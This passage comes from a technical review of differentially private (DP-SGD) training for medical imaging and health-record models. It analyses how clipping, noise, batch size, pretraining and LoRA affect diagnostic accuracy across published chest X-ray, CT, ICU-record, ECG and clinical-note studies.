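Clipping affects difficult cases most, because a record that the model gets badly wrong produces a long gradient. Suppose a batch contains 95 routine X-rays with gradients of length 0.2 and five unusual pneumonia cases with gradients of length 10 that point the opposite way. Without clipping, the pneumonia cases outweigh the routine ones by 50 to 19. Clipping at C = 1 shortens the pneumonia gradients to length 1 and leaves the routine ones unchanged, so the routine cases outweigh the pneumonia cases by 19 to 5. The training step then moves the model in the wrong direction for the pneumonia cases.

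Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, measured this effect on photographs of everyday scenes. For each type of scene, they calculated the average share of each gradient that remained after clipping. With a small C, gradients from the hard types lost far more than those from the easy ones, especially when privacy was strict. A larger C improved accuracy on the hard types and slightly reduced it on the easy ones. In medicine, private training could harm some groups of patients more than others in this way.

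The noise is proportional to C, so earlier theory suggested a smaller C for stricter privacy, but Rehn and colleagues found that a larger one often worked better. They argue that heavy noise keeps the model from learning examples that would otherwise become easy, so the gradients stay long and a small C discards too much of them. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) adds that C affects the stability of training, so no single value suits every network and learning rate.

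Noise causes a separate loss of accuracy. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) trained a language model to judge the sentiment of sentences, once with clipping alone and once with clipping and noise. Under all four clipping settings, the model with noise had the larger error at every checkpoint from step 50 to step 400, though the difference shrank later in training. Noise slowed the learning, but the experiment could not show whether noise or clipping caused more of the final loss.

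The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, because each weight receives its own noise. A network with 49 million weights gets noise seven times as long as a network with one million. The evidence is mixed on whether small networks therefore do better under DP-SGD, as many researchers expected they always would. Abadi and colleagues found that widening their network did not lower its accuracy, and suggested that larger networks may tolerate noise better. Ponomareva and colleagues cite later work in which a large, carefully tuned network beat the previous private record on a standard set of small photographs by about 10%.

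Private training lowers accuracy more on small datasets because each patient takes part in a larger share of the training. Abadi and colleagues obtained an ε of 1.26 with a sampling rate of 1% and σ = 4. With 100,000 X-rays, these settings give batches of 1,000, and for a model with a million weights, the noise in the average gradient has a length of about 4C. With 5,000 X-rays, the batches shrink to 50 and the noise is 20 times as long, about 80C. The hospital could keep batches of 1,000, but each record would then enter 20% of the batches, and σ would have to rise roughly 20-fold to keep ε the same.

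Longer training also uses more of the privacy budget. In the same example, training four times as long raises ε from 1.26 to 2.55, so a hospital that wanted to stay at 1.26 would have to roughly double the noise at every step. A developer using DP-SGD therefore has to choose the maximum number of steps first and calculate σ from it, whereas ordinary training can continue for as long as the model improves. Ponomareva and colleagues nevertheless advise training for longer than usual because, up to a point, the extra steps often help the model more than the added noise hurts it.

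Abadi and colleagues measured the combined effect on small everyday photographs. Their network classified about 80% of the photographs correctly without private training, 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2.

### Design choices

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the activations using the mean and variance of the whole batch. One patient's X-ray therefore affects the activations and gradients of every other X-ray in the batch. Clipping each gradient then no longer limits that patient's total influence, so the privacy proof fails. Group normalisation avoids this by computing the mean and variance within a single image, over groups of channels (the separate feature maps in a layer). Mohammadi and colleagues found that group normalisation was the most common choice among medical studies that reported their normalisation, though some studies removed normalisation.

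The medical studies in their review mostly used compact networks such as ResNet-9 and ResNet-18. These are a sensible choice when data and computing time are limited, but few of the studies compared sizes, so they don't show that compact networks are best. Results on everyday photographs suggest that a larger network can do well with enough tuning. Many of the medical studies also started from a network already trained on other images, which makes private training much easier.

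Sources seem to disagree about batch size because they hold different quantities fixed. Ponomareva and colleagues fix the number of steps. Doubling the batch then almost halves the noise in the average gradient, up to a batch size of about $N\sqrt{\varepsilon/T}$. For N = 100,000 X-rays, ε = 1 and T = 10,000 steps, that is about 1,000. Above this size, the higher sampling rate requires so much extra noise that larger batches bring little benefit.

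Rehn and colleagues instead fix the number of passes through the data, as a hospital with limited computing time would have to. Doubling the batch size then halves the number of training steps, which may leave too few. On one set of photographs, the model needed at least about 20 steps. Under strict privacy, medium-sized batches could work better than very large ones. Abadi and colleagues found that the best batch size was roughly the square root of the number of records, or about 316 for 100,000 X-rays. A hospital with plenty of computing time should probably try larger batches than that.

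The clipping norm, C, and the learning rate need to be tuned together. If C is so small that the program clips every gradient, halving C halves both the signal and the noise, so doubling the learning rate leaves each update unchanged. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest first training without noise and choosing the smallest C that only slightly lowers accuracy. Rehn and colleagues argue that this works only if noise would not make the task much harder, so under strict privacy it can give a C that is too small.

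Data augmentation, which trains the network on slightly altered copies of each image, is standard in ordinary medical imaging but rare with DP-SGD. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this to a fear that the altered copies will make the gradients more variable and the noisy training less stable, but they found no systematic tests of the idea. Leaving out augmentation is cautious, but it may cause some of the accuracy loss that researchers attribute to privacy.

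### Damaged features or a poor classifier?

A diagnostic network has an encoder, which turns an X-ray into a list of numbers called features, and a final classifier, which turns the features into probabilities. Private training might lower accuracy by damaging the features, or by failing to train a classifier that uses good features well. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues developed DP-RGMI (Differential Privacy Representation Geometry for Medical Imaging) to distinguish these two causes.

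They trained a network with 49 million weights to recognise atelectasis (partial lung collapse), an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia, and X-rays with no finding. The main dataset was PadChest, with 110,525 X-rays from 67,205 patients, and they repeated the experiment on CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. The network started with weights learned from labelled everyday photographs (ImageNet), from a general image model trained without labels (DINOv3), or from 213,921 chest X-rays in a fourth dataset, MIMIC-CXR. The privacy guarantee protected each image separately rather than all of a patient's images together.

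To test the features, the researchers froze the encoder after private training and trained a new linear classifier on its output. They define the utilisation gap as the new classifier's AUROC minus that of the original private model. A large gap means the features still contain diagnostic information that the private model doesn't use. The table gives the PadChest results for each starting point at the strictest privacy level. The loss in the features is the drop in the new classifier's AUROC compared with the same test on a non-private encoder.

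| Starting weights | ε | Non-private AUROC | Private AUROC | Loss in the features | Utilisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.888 | 0.745 | 0.061 | 0.080 |
| DINOv3 | 0.7 | 0.895 | 0.756 | 0.081 | 0.061 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.7 | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.030 | 0.034 |

Without privacy, the new classifier and the original one performed almost equally for all three starting points. With privacy, the new classifier did better on every dataset. The gap was especially wide for pneumonia on PadChest, at about 0.10 to 0.11 for all three starting points. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that private training can preserve much of the diagnostic information while making the network worse at using it. That fits the network that started from chest X-rays, but the other two also lost a good deal of information from the features themselves. With DINOv3, damage to the features reduced performance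 more than the failure to use them did.

Two further measures describe how the features changed. Displacement is the average squared distance between an image's features before and after training. Effective dimension estimates how many independent directions the features vary in, and a collapse towards one direction would mean the encoder had lost most of its detail. Neither followed a simple pattern. With ImageNet weights, the effective dimension was 7.8 without privacy, 3.4 at ε = 8.6 and 9.2 at ε = 1.0. With DINOv3 weights, it rose from 2.8 without privacy to 5.1 at ε = 7.7, then fell to 3.9 at ε = 0.7. Across all the private models, neither measure correlated more than weakly with accuracy. The utilisation gap correlated more strongly, but some correlation is expected because its definition includes the private model's AUROC.

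Most of the loss appeared at the loosest privacy level. The ImageNet network fell from 0.888 to 0.766 at ε = 8.6, and tightening ε to 1.0 lowered it by only another 0.021. If the amount of noise were the main cause, the second drop should have been larger. Clipping and the experimental set-up may each explain part of the first drop. Only the non-private networks trained on flipped and rotated copies of the images. The researchers also kept the same learning-rate schedule and batch size of 128 throughout, although Ponomareva and colleagues advise retuning the learning rate for private training.

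If the utilisation gap is wide, a hospital could try retraining only the final classifier before accepting a weaker privacy guarantee. It could not copy the test exactly, because the test trained the new classifier on labelled X-rays without DP. A hospital training one on its patients' records would have to add noise again and use more of the privacy budget. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues leave the size of these effects to future work.

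## How much diagnostic accuracy has private training cost?

In the most detailed study of chest X-rays, private training lowered AUROC by about 0.02 at a loose privacy budget (ε near 8) and by 0.07 at a very strict one (ε near 0.3). Results on other medical data range from almost no loss to performance little better than chance. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude in a January 2026 review that private models can stay clinically acceptable at an ε of about 10, particularly in imaging. At an ε of about 1, they often found large losses, which were worst in small or varied datasets.

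### A review of 74 studies

Mohammadi and colleagues searched four databases on 1 March 2025 and found 2,600 different records. They included studies that applied differential privacy and deep learning to a health task and reported experiments. They read 71 papers in full, kept 51, and added 23 more from reference lists and preprints, so they found nearly a third of the sample by hand. Researchers also seldom publish a private model that failed to learn anything, so the sample probably over-represents successes.

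The results can't be averaged into a single figure for the accuracy lost to private training. The review's accuracy table has 29 rows and uses nine measures, and some rows measure the quality of synthetic images or records instead of diagnostic accuracy. Eleven rows have a private result at only one privacy budget, and no row has results at more than two. Many of the underlying papers also give ε without δ, which makes the budgets hard to compare.

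The results in the table vary widely. Near ε = 1, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in one study of brain-wave and sensor data, while AUROC fell from about 0.98 to 0.70 in a study of tabular data. Results also varied at larger values of ε. Accuracy fell by 0.1 points in one brain MRI study at ε = 10, but by 10 points in another at ε = 5.6. An ε near 10 has often preserved accuracy, but a hospital can't assume it will for a new task.

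Some entries also differ from the original papers. For a network that outlines the liver on CT scans, the table lists a non-private AUROC of 96% next to a private Dice score of 94% at ε = 0.5. *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy* (Ziller, Usynin and colleagues, 2021) reports Dice scores for both, 0.950 without privacy and 0.943 with it at ε = 0.12.

### X-rays and CT scans at different privacy budgets

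Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) tested six privacy budgets on chest X-rays from one German hospital and nine on CT scans from another. For the X-rays, they took a network already trained on 210,652 public chest images, trained it further on 153,502 hospital X-rays, and tested it on 39,809 from other patients. Radiologists had labelled every hospital X-ray for an enlarged heart and congestion, and each lung separately for surrounding fluid, signs of pneumonia, and atelectasis.

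The second network detected pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, a pancreatic cancer, on abdominal CT scans. The researchers trained it from scratch on only 975 scans and tested it on 325. The table shows its AUROC at six privacy budgets. They also tested it at ε = 5, 6 and 7, where its AUROC stayed at about 0.98.

| ε | Chest X-rays | Abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.831 | 0.868 |
| 0.54 | 0.840 | 0.926 |
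| 1.06 | 0.850 | 0.956 |
| 2.04 | 0.858 | 0.975 |
| 4.71 | 0.869 | 0.983 |
| 7.89 (X-ray), 8.0 (CT) | 0.874 | 0.993 |
| No privacy | 0.897 | 0.997 |

The researchers point out that, on the X-rays, the private network at ε = 7.89 reached 97% of the non-private network's AUROC. That percentage overstates how much performance the private network kept, because a network that guesses already scores 0.5. If we count only the AUROC above 0.5, the private network kept 94% of the non-private performance at ε = 7.89 and 83% at ε = 0.29.

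The CT network lost almost nothing at ε = 8 but 13 points at ε = 0.29. One would expect such a steep fall from a small dataset. The loss at ε = 8 was not statistically significant, though a test on 325 patients could easily miss a small difference.

The CT privacy budgets may also be understated. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues give the sampling rate as 512 divided by 1,625, the size of the whole dataset, although only 975 scans were available for training. If their batches averaged 512 training scans, each scan entered more than half of the batches instead of about a third, and the true ε is higher than reported.

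Private training reduced accuracy more for some diagnoses than for others. At ε = 7.89, AUROC fell by 0.038 for congestion but by only 0.016 for fluid around the right lung. The loss had almost no correlation with the number of examples of a finding (0.06). Findings that the non-private network recognised well tended to lose less AUROC, with a correlation of 0.44. Both correlations are based on only eight findings, so the 0.44 could easily be due to chance.

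Older patients did slightly worse than younger ones with and without privacy, and strict privacy widened the difference a little:

| Patients in the X-ray test set | No privacy | ε = 7.89 | ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.895 | 0.871 | 0.827 |
| Women | 0.901 | 0.876 | 0.839 |
| Under 30 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.865 |
| 30 to 59 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.852 |
| 60 to 69 | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.830 |
| 70 to 79 | 0.887 | 0.863 | 0.817 |
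| 80 and over | 0.882 | 0.855 | 0.813 |

Patients under 30 lost the least, even though they were the smallest age group. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that young patients cooperate better during the X-ray and have fewer other illnesses, which makes their images easier to read. The under-30s' advantage in plain accuracy grew from 4.0 percentage points without private training to 7.1 at ε = 0.29.

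The CT results for subgroups are less certain. At ε = 0.29, accuracy was 9.5 points lower in the second-oldest quarter of patients than in the others, compared with 0.3 points lower without private training. But that quarter had only 79 test patients, and the gap varied a lot between the three networks the researchers trained. They conclude that private training did little to increase unfairness except at very strict privacy budgets. That seems right for the X-rays, but the CT test is too small to settle the question.

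### Larger losses in 2021

Three years earlier, Ziller and colleagues had measured a much larger loss on chest X-rays of children, in what was to their knowledge the first study to report ε for classifying medical images. They trained a network on 4,389 images to recognise pneumonia. Its average AUROC fell from 0.960 without privacy to 0.848 at ε = 0.52, and loosening the privacy budget to ε = 2.69 raised it only to 0.882.

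Results from private training also varied more between runs, from 0.814 to 0.881 at the strict privacy budget, compared with 0.946 to 0.971 without private training. A hospital that trains a single private model can't know beforehand whether that model will be one of the better ones.

Privacy may not explain the whole loss of accuracy, because Ziller and colleagues also changed the optimiser. They trained the non-private network with Adam, which adapts the size of each weight's updates, and the private ones with plain stochastic gradient descent. They used the same learning rate for both.

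By 2024 the loss at a similar budget had roughly halved. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues reported a loss of 0.057 at ε = 0.54 on adult X-rays. They used 35 times as many training images as the earlier study and started with a network already trained on other chest X-rays. Because the two studies covered different patients and findings, comparing them can't separate the benefit of more data from that of earlier training. Later experiments suggest that earlier training matters. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) attributes much of the difference to the kind of images a network is trained on first.

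The 2021 liver segmentation network lost very little accuracy even at ε = 0.12. Segmentation may be easier to learn privately because every image comes with thousands of labelled pixels, and the liver is large. However, the privacy guarantee covers a single CT slice, and each patient contributes many. Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that a real deployment would need a guarantee for the whole patient, which would require more noise.

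### Results at another hospital

Most studies test a model on images from the hospital that supplied the training data, but hospitals often use models trained elsewhere. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2023), in *Preserving privacy in domain transfer of medical AI models*, studied this kind of transfer using 591,682 chest X-rays in five datasets from four countries. They trained one private and one non-private network on each dataset, then tested each network on the other four. The private networks had privacy budgets of ε = 0.72 to 1.17 per image.

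The table shows the average AUROC over four diseases and a "healthy" label.

| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset, no privacy | Trained elsewhere, no privacy | Trained elsewhere, ε ≈ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ChestX-ray14 (US) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| CheXpert (US) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| UKA-CXR (Germany) | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

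Accuracy fell far more when networks were tested on another hospital's data than when they were trained privately. Loosening the privacy budget, or removing privacy altogether, hardly improved accuracy at other hospitals. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues attribute this to private training reducing overfitting. A non-private network can learn details that help only at its own hospital, such as the look of a particular scanner's images, and losing those details does no harm elsewhere. Radiologists labelled some of the datasets and software that reads reports labelled others, and this difference may lower the scores of both private and non-private networks.

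The data don't fully support the paper's title, which says that privacy comes "at no performance costs". In the 20 combinations of training and test datasets, the private network scored lower in 11, higher in six and the same in three, using the rounded figures. Its AUROC was about 0.005 lower on average. For detecting an enlarged heart, AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.81, a statistically significant difference. Each statistical test on the averages compared only four training datasets, so it had little chance of detecting a small drop.

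The results by age and sex were similar. Most groups differed by about 0.01 or less on average, and the main exception was a loss of 0.04 among Vietnamese patients aged 70 or over, a group with only 149 test images.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues argue that tests at other hospitals matter most because almost any clinical model will be used on patients from elsewhere. That is true of a model that a company sells widely, but a hospital that trains a network for its own patients should expect the larger accuracy losses measured within one hospital. Private training also took about ten times as long on average.

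### Health records

Early results on health records were much worse. In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020), Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues used records of 21,877 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, a public American database. Their models predicted whether a patient would die in intensive care, stay longer than three days, or need vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). For each task they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted measurements.

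| Task | Model | AUROC, no privacy | AUROC, private | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Neural network | 0.79 | 0.53 | 2.65 |
| Death | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.60 | 3.54 |
| Long stay | Neural network | 0.67 | 0.61 | 2.65 |
| Long stay | Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.60 | 3.54 |
| Vasopressors | Neural network | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Vasopressors | Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

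The private neural network could barely distinguish patients who died from those who survived. Death was the rarest of the three outcomes, and Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that private training suppresses what a model can learn from rare cases. To support this, they estimated how much each group of training patients helped the logistic regression predict correctly. Without privacy, the records of patients who died helped most, but with privacy the records of survivors did. For Black test patients, the most helpful records came from Black patients without privacy and from white patients with it. The usual fairness measures changed little, probably because the private models had become poor for everyone.

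The same team trained a network on 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. With private training at ε = 0.84, its average AUROC over 14 diseases fell from 0.84 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. They concluded that a larger dataset does not improve the trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

Suriyakumar and colleagues' settings give reason to doubt that conclusion. At an ε of 174,000, which offers practically no protection, the X-ray network still reached only 0.51. To loosen the privacy guarantee, they lowered the noise multiplier from 1.0 to 0.1 but raised the clipping norm from 1 to 5. The noise is the product of the two, so it only halved even though the guarantee almost disappeared. Better settings would probably have preserved much more accuracy.

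The cross-hospital study supports this. Its private networks scored between 0.67 and 0.75 on the same collection of X-rays, called ChestX-ray14 in that study, although the networks had trained on images from other hospitals. The scores are not strictly comparable because that test covered five labels instead of 14, but they are far better than guessing.

Suriyakumar and colleagues trained models on earlier years of health records and tested them on later ones, including a period when the hospital switched its record software. They found no significant link between stronger privacy and a smaller drop in performance. The steady results between hospitals may therefore not extend to health records, though models this weak are a poor test of robustness.

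*A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (Tertulino, 2025) found that differential privacy barely reduced AUROC for predicting hospital deaths, from 0.898 to 0.896. The study used 466,351 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV and treated five care units as separate participants in federated learning. The privacy budgets ranged from ε = 1.19 for the emergency department, by far the largest unit, to 9.12 for the labour and delivery unit.

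The alarms changed much more than the AUROC. With private training, sensitivity rose from 44% to 67%, while precision, the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 22% to 14%. About 2% of the patients died. At these rates, in 10,000 admissions with 198 deaths, the private model would flag about 45 more of the patients who die and raise about 520 more false alarms. Tertulino chose an alarm threshold separately for each model, and a different threshold could reverse much of that change.

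Tertulino also measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is very sensitive to false alarms when an outcome is rare. It was 0.255 without private training and 0.215 with it, but the comparison appears to use one run of each model. Five non-private runs elsewhere in the paper averaged 0.230 with a standard deviation of 0.019, so chance differences between runs could explain much of the drop.

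Two features of the study may make the result look better than it is. The model's inputs included the number of diagnosis and procedure codes a patient received during the whole admission, which a doctor would not know at the start. The training data also contained artificial records, which software created by blending real ones to make deaths less rare. One real patient can influence many blended records, but the privacy calculation treats each record as separate, so the true ε for patients who died could be much higher than the reported one.

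### Heart recordings and clinical notes

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices*, Akyol, Szeląg and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress and reconstruct normal electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The system flags a new recording as abnormal when the network reconstructs it badly. This method needs no labelled examples of disease, but it depends on small differences in how accurately the network reconstructs each recording.

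The training data were 6,294 normal ECGs split among ten simulated hospitals. The best network reached an AUROC of 0.782 in federated training without privacy noise. With private training at stricter budgets, AUROC fell as low as about 0.61, and the researchers recommend ε = 4 as a compromise. Each hospital added its own noise, and the smallest had just 27 recordings, which provide very little signal to outweigh that noise.

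Private training has substantially reduced the accuracy of language models that read clinical notes. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained a model with one billion weights on 44,778 hospital discharge summaries to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes. They mainly measured accuracy with the micro-F1 score, which uses the same formula as the Dice score but counts correct and incorrect codes across all notes instead of pixels.

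The non-private model scored 0.521. With DP-SGD, it scored 0.304 at ε = 6 and 0.258 at ε = 2. The best private method at ε = 6, in which a smaller model learns from larger private ones, scored only 0.330. The non-private model got about 10% of its yes-or-no decisions about codes wrong, while the model with DP-SGD got 25% wrong at ε = 6.

Despite this large loss, private training gave little visible protection against Dufour and Duncan's membership attack, which had an AUROC of only 0.565 against the non-private model and about 0.5 against the private ones. However, the attack was fairly simple. It used the model's outputs but did not compare each note against reference models, which the strongest attacks do. The DP guarantee also covers those stronger attacks, so the small difference between 0.565 and 0.5 understates its value.

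### Differences between types of data

The table compares the main diagnostic results with three more from the review, which does not give dataset sizes. Where a row has two privacy budgets, the private results are listed in the same order.

| Data and task | Size | ε | Measure | No privacy | Private | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, eight findings | 153,502 images | 7.89; 0.29 | AUROC | 0.897 | 0.874; 0.831 | Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues |
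| Abdominal CT, pancreatic cancer | 975 scans | 8.0; 0.54 | AUROC | 0.997 | 0.993; 0.926 | Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues |
| Children's X-rays, pneumonia | 4,389 images | 2.69; 0.52 | AUROC | 0.960 | 0.882; 0.848 | Ziller and colleagues |
| Intensive care records, death | 21,877 stays in total | 2.65 | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.53 | Suriyakumar and colleagues |
| Admission records, death | 466,351 admissions in total | 1.19 to 9.12 | AUROC | 0.898 | 0.896 | Tertulino |
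| Discharge notes, diagnosis codes | 44,778 notes | 6; 2 | Micro-F1 | 0.521 | 0.304; 0.258 | Dufour and Duncan |
| Brain MRI | – | 10; 1 | Accuracy | 90.1% | 90%; 81.6% | Mohammadi and colleagues |
| Magnified skin photographs | – | 10; 3 | Accuracy | 69% | 61%; about 43% | Mohammadi and colleagues |
| Tissue slides | – | 10; 2.9 | Accuracy | 82% | 78%; 81% | Mohammadi and colleagues |

Dataset size explains only part of the variation in lost accuracy. At an ε of about 8, the CT network lost less than the X-ray network despite having less than a hundredth as many training examples. The CT task was probably easier, since the non-private network solved it almost perfectly. The model trained on discharge notes lost far more than the X-ray network at a similar ε, although it had tens of thousands of notes to learn from. It had to choose among 50 codes, and did so only moderately well even without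 private training.

Mohammadi and colleagues list tissue slides, skin photographs and recordings of disordered speech among the more vulnerable types of data. Their table gives little support for this claim about slides, where the loss was one to four points. The private network was also more accurate at the stricter privacy budget, which suggests that chance or a difference in set-up affected the result. The evidence for skin photographs is clearer but comes from a single study.

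### What a loss means for patients

A small drop in sensitivity or specificity can affect many people when a hospital screens a large population. Suppose 10,000 people take a test for a disease that 5% of them have. If private training lowers the model's sensitivity from 85% to 80%, the model misses 100 of the 500 cases instead of 75. If specificity also falls from 90% to 88%, another 190 healthy people get a false alarm.

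The AUROC losses above cannot be converted directly into missed cases, because sensitivity also depends on the threshold at which the model flags a case. In the 2024 X-ray study, AUROC improved steadily as the privacy budget loosened, while sensitivity and specificity changed less regularly. A hospital choosing between two private models would need the sensitivity and specificity of each at the threshold it plans to use.

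Researchers have rarely checked whether private models still give trustworthy probabilities. Only two of the 29 rows in the review's accuracy table use a measure that reflects calibration. One is an error score from a study that predicted how long patients would survive, which rose from about 17 without privacy to 18 at ε = 8 and 21 at ε = 1 (lower is better). Tertulino suspects that poorer calibration caused the shift in alarms on hospital records, but did not measure calibration.

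The studies described here tested models on stored data. No doctors used the predictions, and the studies did not follow what happened to patients. A radiologist who examines every X-ray anyway might catch most of the cases that a private model misses. If a hospital instead uses the model to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, the same errors could delay treatment.

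## What reduces the loss of accuracy?

Private training loses less accuracy when it starts from a network pretrained on similar images. In a 2026 comparison on chest X-rays with ε of at most 1, networks pretrained on everyday photographs lost an average of 0.178 in AUROC, while those pretrained on other chest X-rays lost 0.051. More data, larger batches and training fewer weights can also help, though their benefits vary more between datasets.

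### Why the starting weights matter

A network with random starting weights has to use noisy gradients to learn everything from detecting edges to recognising an enlarged heart. With pretraining, the network learns most of this beforehand from other images, usually without noise. The hospital then adapts the network to its own patients with DP-SGD, a stage called fine-tuning. The noise is as large as when training from random weights, but the network needs smaller changes and often fewer steps. Pretraining on other people's images also uses none of the privacy budget of the hospital's patients.

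*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, which reports the comparison, cites another explanation from earlier work. In this explanation, the error is a landscape where each location is one setting of the network's weights and lower ground means fewer mistakes. Noisy training steps are bad at finding a good valley but can still move downhill inside one, so pretraining helps by starting the network in a good valley.

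### Five starting points for chest X-rays

The researchers trained 125 networks of one design, each with 49.5 million weights, using five datasets that together hold 591,884 chest X-rays from four countries. The networks learned to recognise atelectasis, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia, and X-rays with no finding. For each combination of starting point and dataset, they trained a non-private baseline and four private networks, with ε limits of 1, 3, 6 and 9 per image.

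Training started from one of five sets of weights. One set was random. The ImageNet weights came from training on labelled everyday photographs, and the DINOv3 weights came from self-supervised learning, which needs no labels, on about 1.7 billion web images. The researchers produced the other two sets by training on 153,255 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR with labels for the same five findings, once without differential privacy and once with DP-SGD at ε = 7.93.

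The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five datasets, except in the column for VinDr-CXR, the smallest dataset. The last three columns are also for ε ≤ 1. Because of rounding, some losses differ by 0.001 from those calculated from the columns beside them.

| Starting weights | No privacy | ε ≤ 1 | Loss | VinDr-CXR | Unseen hospital | Worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.051 | 0.905 | 0.765 | 0.782 |
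| Chest X-rays, private pretraining | 0.844 | 0.772 | 0.073 | 0.854 | 0.706 | 0.697 |
| DINOv3 | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.125 | 0.779 | 0.673 | 0.663 |
| ImageNet | 0.846 | 0.668 | 0.178 | 0.594 | 0.629 | 0.613 |
| Random | 0.639 | 0.521 | 0.118 | 0.522 | 0.510 | 0.498 |

The choice among the four pretrained networks hardly mattered without differential privacy, but at ε ≤ 1 it determined whether the resulting network was useful. With a network pretrained on chest X-rays, private training lowered average sensitivity from 81% to 78% and specificity from 78% to 72%. With one pretrained on ImageNet, it lowered sensitivity from 79% to 67% and specificity from about 76% to 59%.

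The choice of pretraining data mattered most on VinDr-CXR, which has only 12,000 training images, of which 51 show atelectasis. At ε ≤ 1, the network pretrained on chest X-rays (without differential privacy) scored 0.311 higher on this dataset than the one pretrained on ImageNet, compared with 0.097 to 0.145 higher on the four larger datasets.

Some of this advantage comes from the design of the experiment. The networks pretrained on chest X-rays had already learned the same five findings and kept their trained classifier, whereas the ImageNet and DINOv3 networks started with an untrained one. They also used half the learning rate of the others in private training. On VinDr-CXR at ε ≤ 1, the leading network performed best after two passes through the training images, and on PadChest after one, so most of its accuracy there probably came from pretraining on MIMIC-CXR rather than from the private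 training. A hospital that wants to detect something the pretraining labels did not cover should expect a smaller benefit.

Stopping early did not strengthen the privacy guarantee, because the researchers picked the best version after training ended, so the ε of the whole run applies. A hospital that planned a short run in advance could add less noise or report a smaller ε.

The study's title says that the pretraining domain (the kind of images) matters more than the training objective (with or without labels). Switching from ImageNet to chest X-rays raised AUROC by 0.153 at ε ≤ 1, and switching from ImageNet to DINOv3 raised it by 0.064. The study did not include a network pretrained on chest X-rays without labels, because no public one existed for this design. DINOv3 was also trained on more than a thousand times as many images as ImageNet contains, so its gain may not come from training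 without labels. The evidence is therefore stronger for the practical advice to start from chest X-rays than for the title's general claim.

To test the networks on unseen hospitals, the researchers trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth. The earlier cross-hospital study had found that private training barely reduced accuracy in such a test. Here the loss of accuracy depended on the starting weights. With private training, average AUROC fell from 0.803 to 0.765 for networks that started from chest X-ray weights, and from 0.785 to 0.629 for those that started from ImageNet weights. The privacy budget allowed only one to ten passes through the combined training data, which may have affected the ImageNet networks most because they had more left to learn.

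The German dataset was an exception. When the researchers held it out at ε ≤ 1, ImageNet weights did slightly better than chest X-ray weights (0.674 against 0.662). The German images come mainly from intensive care, while those in MIMIC-CXR come from patients who arrived at an emergency department. Pretraining on the same type of image may therefore not be enough if the patients differ.

For the last column of the table, the researchers measured AUROC separately for men, women and three age bands, and took the lowest value in each dataset. The worst subgroup was usually patients aged 70 or over. Private training lowered its AUROC by 0.059 with chest X-ray weights and by 0.177 with ImageNet weights. The networks with random weights had one of the smallest gaps between age groups, but only because their accuracy was close to chance for every group.

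The researchers trained each network only once, so their confidence intervals account for the choice of test patients but not for random variation from the noise. Chest X-ray weights still came first in all 20 combinations of dataset and ε limit under private training, which is unlikely to be chance. It remains untested whether they would also do so with other types of scan or a different family of networks.

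### Training fewer weights

The noise vector gets longer as more weights are trained, so a hospital can shorten it by freezing most of the network. The simplest method is to train only the final classifier, which has 3,845 weights in this network.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes more of the network at a moderate cost. It freezes a layer's weight matrix $W$ and adds a correction made from two narrow matrices:

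$$W' = W + BA$$

A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights. If $A$ has 16 rows and $B$ has 16 columns, they have only 61,440 weights between them. In the pretraining study, LoRA trained 2.2 million weights in total, which makes the noise vector almost five times shorter for the same clipping norm and noise multiplier.

LoRA improves accuracy and reduces computation in private training, but it does not lower ε. *DP-SAPF* (2026) states a theorem that full fine-tuning and LoRA have the same privacy guarantee if the clipping norm, noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps are the same. *PrivMedChat* (2026), which uses LoRA to train a medical chatbot privately, explains that LoRA needs less memory and so permits larger batches.

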